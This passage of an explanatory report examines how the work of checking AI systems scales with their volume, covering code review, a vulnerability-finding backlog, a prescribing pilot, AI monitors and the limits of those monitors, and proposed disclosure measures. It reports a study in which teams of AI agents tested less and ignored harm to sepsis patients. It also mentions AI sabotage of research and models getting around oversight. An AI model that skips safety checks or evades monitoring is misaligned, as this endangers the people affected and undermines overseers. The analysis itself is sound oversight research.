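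Both methods give a cost of $9 to $10 per workday, but they differ on how much of it pays for electricity. Based on measurements by Zeinali and colleagues, electricity at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour would be only about 0.4% of the cost. They used published rental prices, which include the owner's profit, and measured the energy used by computer components but not by cooling. The true electricity requirement is probably between the two estimates.

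The number of tokens in a workday could matter more than either correction. Both estimates are based on work that AI can already do fairly well. If harder jobs took 100 million tokens a day, the second method would give 25,000 terawatt-hours, which is most of the electricity the world now generates. AI would then be able to do those jobs long before there was enough power for it to take over many of them, unless it first became much more efficient.

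## Oversight load: how supervision scales with volume

Electricity and chips limit how much work AI can take over, and so does the time that people and machines have to check it. Oversight load is the effort needed to check what deployed AI systems do to a stated standard:

oversight load = volume of AI activity × share checked × effort per check

Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a day to a company's software, and the company wants people to review 35% of them, spending 12 minutes on each. The load is 70 hours a day, or ten reviewers each reading code for seven hours.

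Benchmark scores help a company decide how closely to check a model, because they show how often it fails on test tasks. But they are little help in predicting the oversight load, because they don't show how many tasks the model will do. If a better model cuts the error rate from 10% to 5% and the company gives it seven times as much work, the number of errors rises 3.5-fold. Companies also give better models longer tasks, which can take longer to check.

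### What a fixed staff can catch

Suppose the agents' output grows sevenfold, as Google's broad token total did in the year to May 2026, while the company keeps the same ten reviewers. They still read 350 changes a day, but that is now 5% of 7,000, a seventh of the previous share. If they choose changes at random and notice every fault in the ones they read, then:

chance of catching at least one of n faults = 1 − (1 − share checked)^n

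| | 1,000 changes a day, 35% checked | 7,000 changes a day, 5% checked |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a single fault | 35% | 5% |
| Chance of catching at least one of 20 faults | 99.98% | 64% |
| Faults missed per day, if 1% of changes have one | 6.5 | 66.5 |

Missed faults rise tenfold although volume rises only sevenfold, because the reviewers still catch just 3.5 faults a day. To bring missed faults back down to 6.5 a day without more reviewers, the agents would have to cut their fault rate from 1% to about 0.1%. The reviewers could instead keep reading 35% of the changes, but they would have only 1.7 minutes for each.

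A small sample works much better for finding a recurring fault. If a fault affects 1% of changes, a random sample of 300 will include at least one affected change 95% of the time, whether the company makes 7,000 changes or 7 million. The oversight load therefore grows with volume when the company needs to stop every faulty change, but hardly at all when it only needs to know how common a fault is.

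### Code review at Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that human code review had become "a new bottleneck" as its staff produced more code. Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code, and the amount of merged code had grown eightfold since 2024. If engineers spent five hours a week reviewing colleagues' code in 2024, they would need 40 hours a week to review the larger volume at the same pace.

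In one project in April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut a class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. At 15 minutes a fix, reviewing them all would take 200 hours, or five working weeks, and would account for most of the human labour in the project.

Review may also be a problem outside AI companies. Anthropic notes that on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, developers recorded about a billion code changes in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Many of those changes may need no review, so the figures are a better indication of growth in volume than of growth in review load.

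### The queue of software flaws

AI-found security flaws have created a longer queue. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic itself also searches open-source software and reports the flaws it finds to each project's maintainers.

Benchmarks show only the progress in finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in an academic test called CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains shows what happened to the flaws its models found, as of 2 November:

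| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without the outside review. That leaves about 28,000 findings that the firms had not reviewed and Anthropic had not sent to maintainers. Even if the firms did all their reviews in the seven months after Glasswing began, they completed only about 900 a month. At that rate, reviewing the remaining findings would take over two and a half years. In October, Anthropic described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

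Anthropic also publishes a ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 7,349 entries in it, according to Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed and listed 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. The rest were duplicates, withdrawn findings and flaws Anthropic had not yet reported.

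VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calculates that Anthropic added 11,813 findings in about two months, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. The count of 15 makes the repair work look slower than it was. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that VulnCheck relied on the ledger's status labels, while the dashboard's total of 629 fixes includes every fix that maintainers released, even if they never answered Anthropic. The dashboard had shown 421 fixes in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). By the dashboard's count, maintainers fixed 208 flaws in the two months, still only one for every 57 new findings.

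The ledger combines the load of checking AI's findings with the load of acting on them. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's reports, and writing, testing and releasing a fix takes time, so not all of the 4,866 flaws were waiting for someone to check them.

Some of the checking has since moved to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes a service that sends the model's reports, without human review, to projects that ask for them. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had not yet assessed nine. The outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes real bugs that maintainers already knew about or did not intend to fix.

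Maintainers can't rely on the model's severity ratings to decide which reports to read first, either. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity. Checking findings before reporting them can help. KIberblick, which runs its own, much smaller AI search, verifies each finding, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported.

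### Reducing checks on purpose in Utah

A regulator can also plan from the start for people to check a smaller share as volume grows. In a Utah pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and from then on checks a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, October 2026).

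If the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3%. After 500 cases without an error, the limit falls to 0.6%. Both limits assume that later patients resemble the early ones and that the physician would notice a mistake.

Rare errors could still get through. An error that affects one patient in 2,000 has a 78% chance of not appearing in the first 500 cases. If the service later treated 100,000 people, about 50 would be affected. Utah limits the possible harm by allowing the AI to choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The same schedule would be much harder to justify for a drug that can cause dangerous bleeding.

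How the physician's workload grows depends on how the weekly sample is set. Reviewing a fixed 20 cases takes the same amount of work however many patients use the service, while reviewing 5% of cases takes more work in proportion to the number of cases.

### Using AI to check AI

Companies can also use AI models to monitor other AI models. If the number of monitors grows with the number of agents, the monitors can keep reading everything. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems leave extensive logs and that companies can monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human staff.

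Monitors use computing power that could otherwise run more agents. If monitoring takes a tenth as much compute as the work it covers, a company with a fixed number of chips gives up about 9% of its agents' output. If a monitor repeats each task in full to compare the results, the company gives up half.

People still have to investigate the monitors' warnings. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of changes, 7,000 changes a day produce about 140 false alarms, which the ten reviewers in the earlier example could handle. At 50,000 changes a day, they would face 1,000 false alarms, almost three times as many as they could read. AI monitoring reduces the human load at any given volume, but that load still grows with volume unless the monitors become more accurate.

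Monitors miss problems too. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they merge. Anthropic estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the AI reviewer adds something to human review, but about two-thirds of the bugs would have got past both.

More copies of a monitor can't find faults that every copy misses. Suppose half of an agent's faults come from misunderstandings that the monitor shares, and the monitor misses all of these but catches 90% of the others. It then catches 45% of all faults, and a hundred more copies could raise this to at most 50%. Even another developer's model may miss some of the same faults, because developers often train on similar data.

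### Why teams of agents check less

Agents may also check less when they work in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. Within each comparison, all the agents used the same Anthropic model.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

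With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On another task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A test of one agent is therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same agents will behave, even when the tester knows how capable the model is.

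Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Using another AI model to read the agents' records, they found that teams ran the complete program on real data less often, noticed harm to patients less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap but explained the news recommender's results less well.

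Extra reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when told to look for safety problems in the whole system, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to make one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any file. So the amount of checking matters less if nobody is responsible for the whole result, because eight agents can each approve their own part of a program without any of them testing the whole.

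The safety score rewards caution regardless of cost, so a program that treated every patient would get a perfect score while spending $4,000 per patient. Part of the gap could therefore reflect greater concern for cost rather than carelessness, although the drop in testing is harder to defend. The results also come only from Anthropic's models, usually with about 30 runs per model and arrangement on the two programming jobs.

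### Does the load depend more on stakes than on volume?

Volume may seem the wrong thing to measure, since a million suggested email replies may need less checking than one decision to release a powerful model. A simple rule supports this view. A check is worth its cost if:

chance of a fault × harm from the fault × chance of catching it > cost of the check

Suppose a review costs $20 and catches every fault. If 1% of changes have a fault, a review is worthwhile only when a fault would do more than $2,000 of damage. If the fault rate falls to 0.1%, the damage would have to exceed $20,000. Whether a change is worth reviewing depends on how likely it is to have a fault and how much damage the fault would do, not on how many changes there are.

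Volume then determines how many checks that adds up to. Ten times as many changes that each deserve a $20 review require ten times as much review. A world token total would predict this badly, because it combines email replies with decisions about power stations. A better calculation treats each kind of work separately:

oversight load = sum over all kinds of work of (volume × share checked × effort per check)

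More reliable AI can offset growth in volume, but reliability has to improve quickly. If the volume of one kind of work grows sevenfold and nobody checks it, the fault rate has to fall to a seventh to keep the number of faults constant. Long tasks still seem to need considerable supervision, since people at OpenAI had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

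Stakes and volume can also rise together. Chan and colleagues expect automated researchers to produce more code, experiments and decisions for people to review. If AI research speeds up, each decision to develop a new model could also bring a larger jump in capability. Chan and colleagues call the oversight needed "oversight demand". Their "oversight gap" is the difference between that demand and the oversight achieved. A company with enough reviewers can still leave a gap if it decides that checking costs too much or takes too long.

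### What companies would have to report

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and its consequences. Several would help outsiders estimate the oversight load inside an AI company. The ratings below are theirs.

| What the company would report | What it shows | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it divides its compute, including internal use of AI | Volume | Moderate to high | High |
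| Which actions AI may take without human approval | Intended share checked | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| How much time researchers spend reviewing AI output | Human effort | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| How many faults AI output contains, by level of review | Faults that checks miss or catch | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| How often its checks catch an AI told to sabotage research | Quality of the checks | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |

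No single measure of oversight would be enough. A rule that requires human approval doesn't show whether the person read the work or just clicked a button. Review time could fall because AI had become more reliable or because staff had stopped looking. The number of known faults could also fall because people were checking less. To tell these cases apart, a company could thoroughly review a random sample of AI output every month and publish the fault rate alongside the share of output that people normally check.

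The companies would collect most of these figures themselves, so outsiders would need some way to verify them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. Publishing only totals would protect commercial secrets but could hide a company that checks far less than the others.

Existing rules require much less. Chan and colleagues report that the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of the compute used in training, which doesn't show how much AI a company runs afterwards. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. But these descriptions need not include the number of agents a company runs or the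 share of their work that anyone checks.
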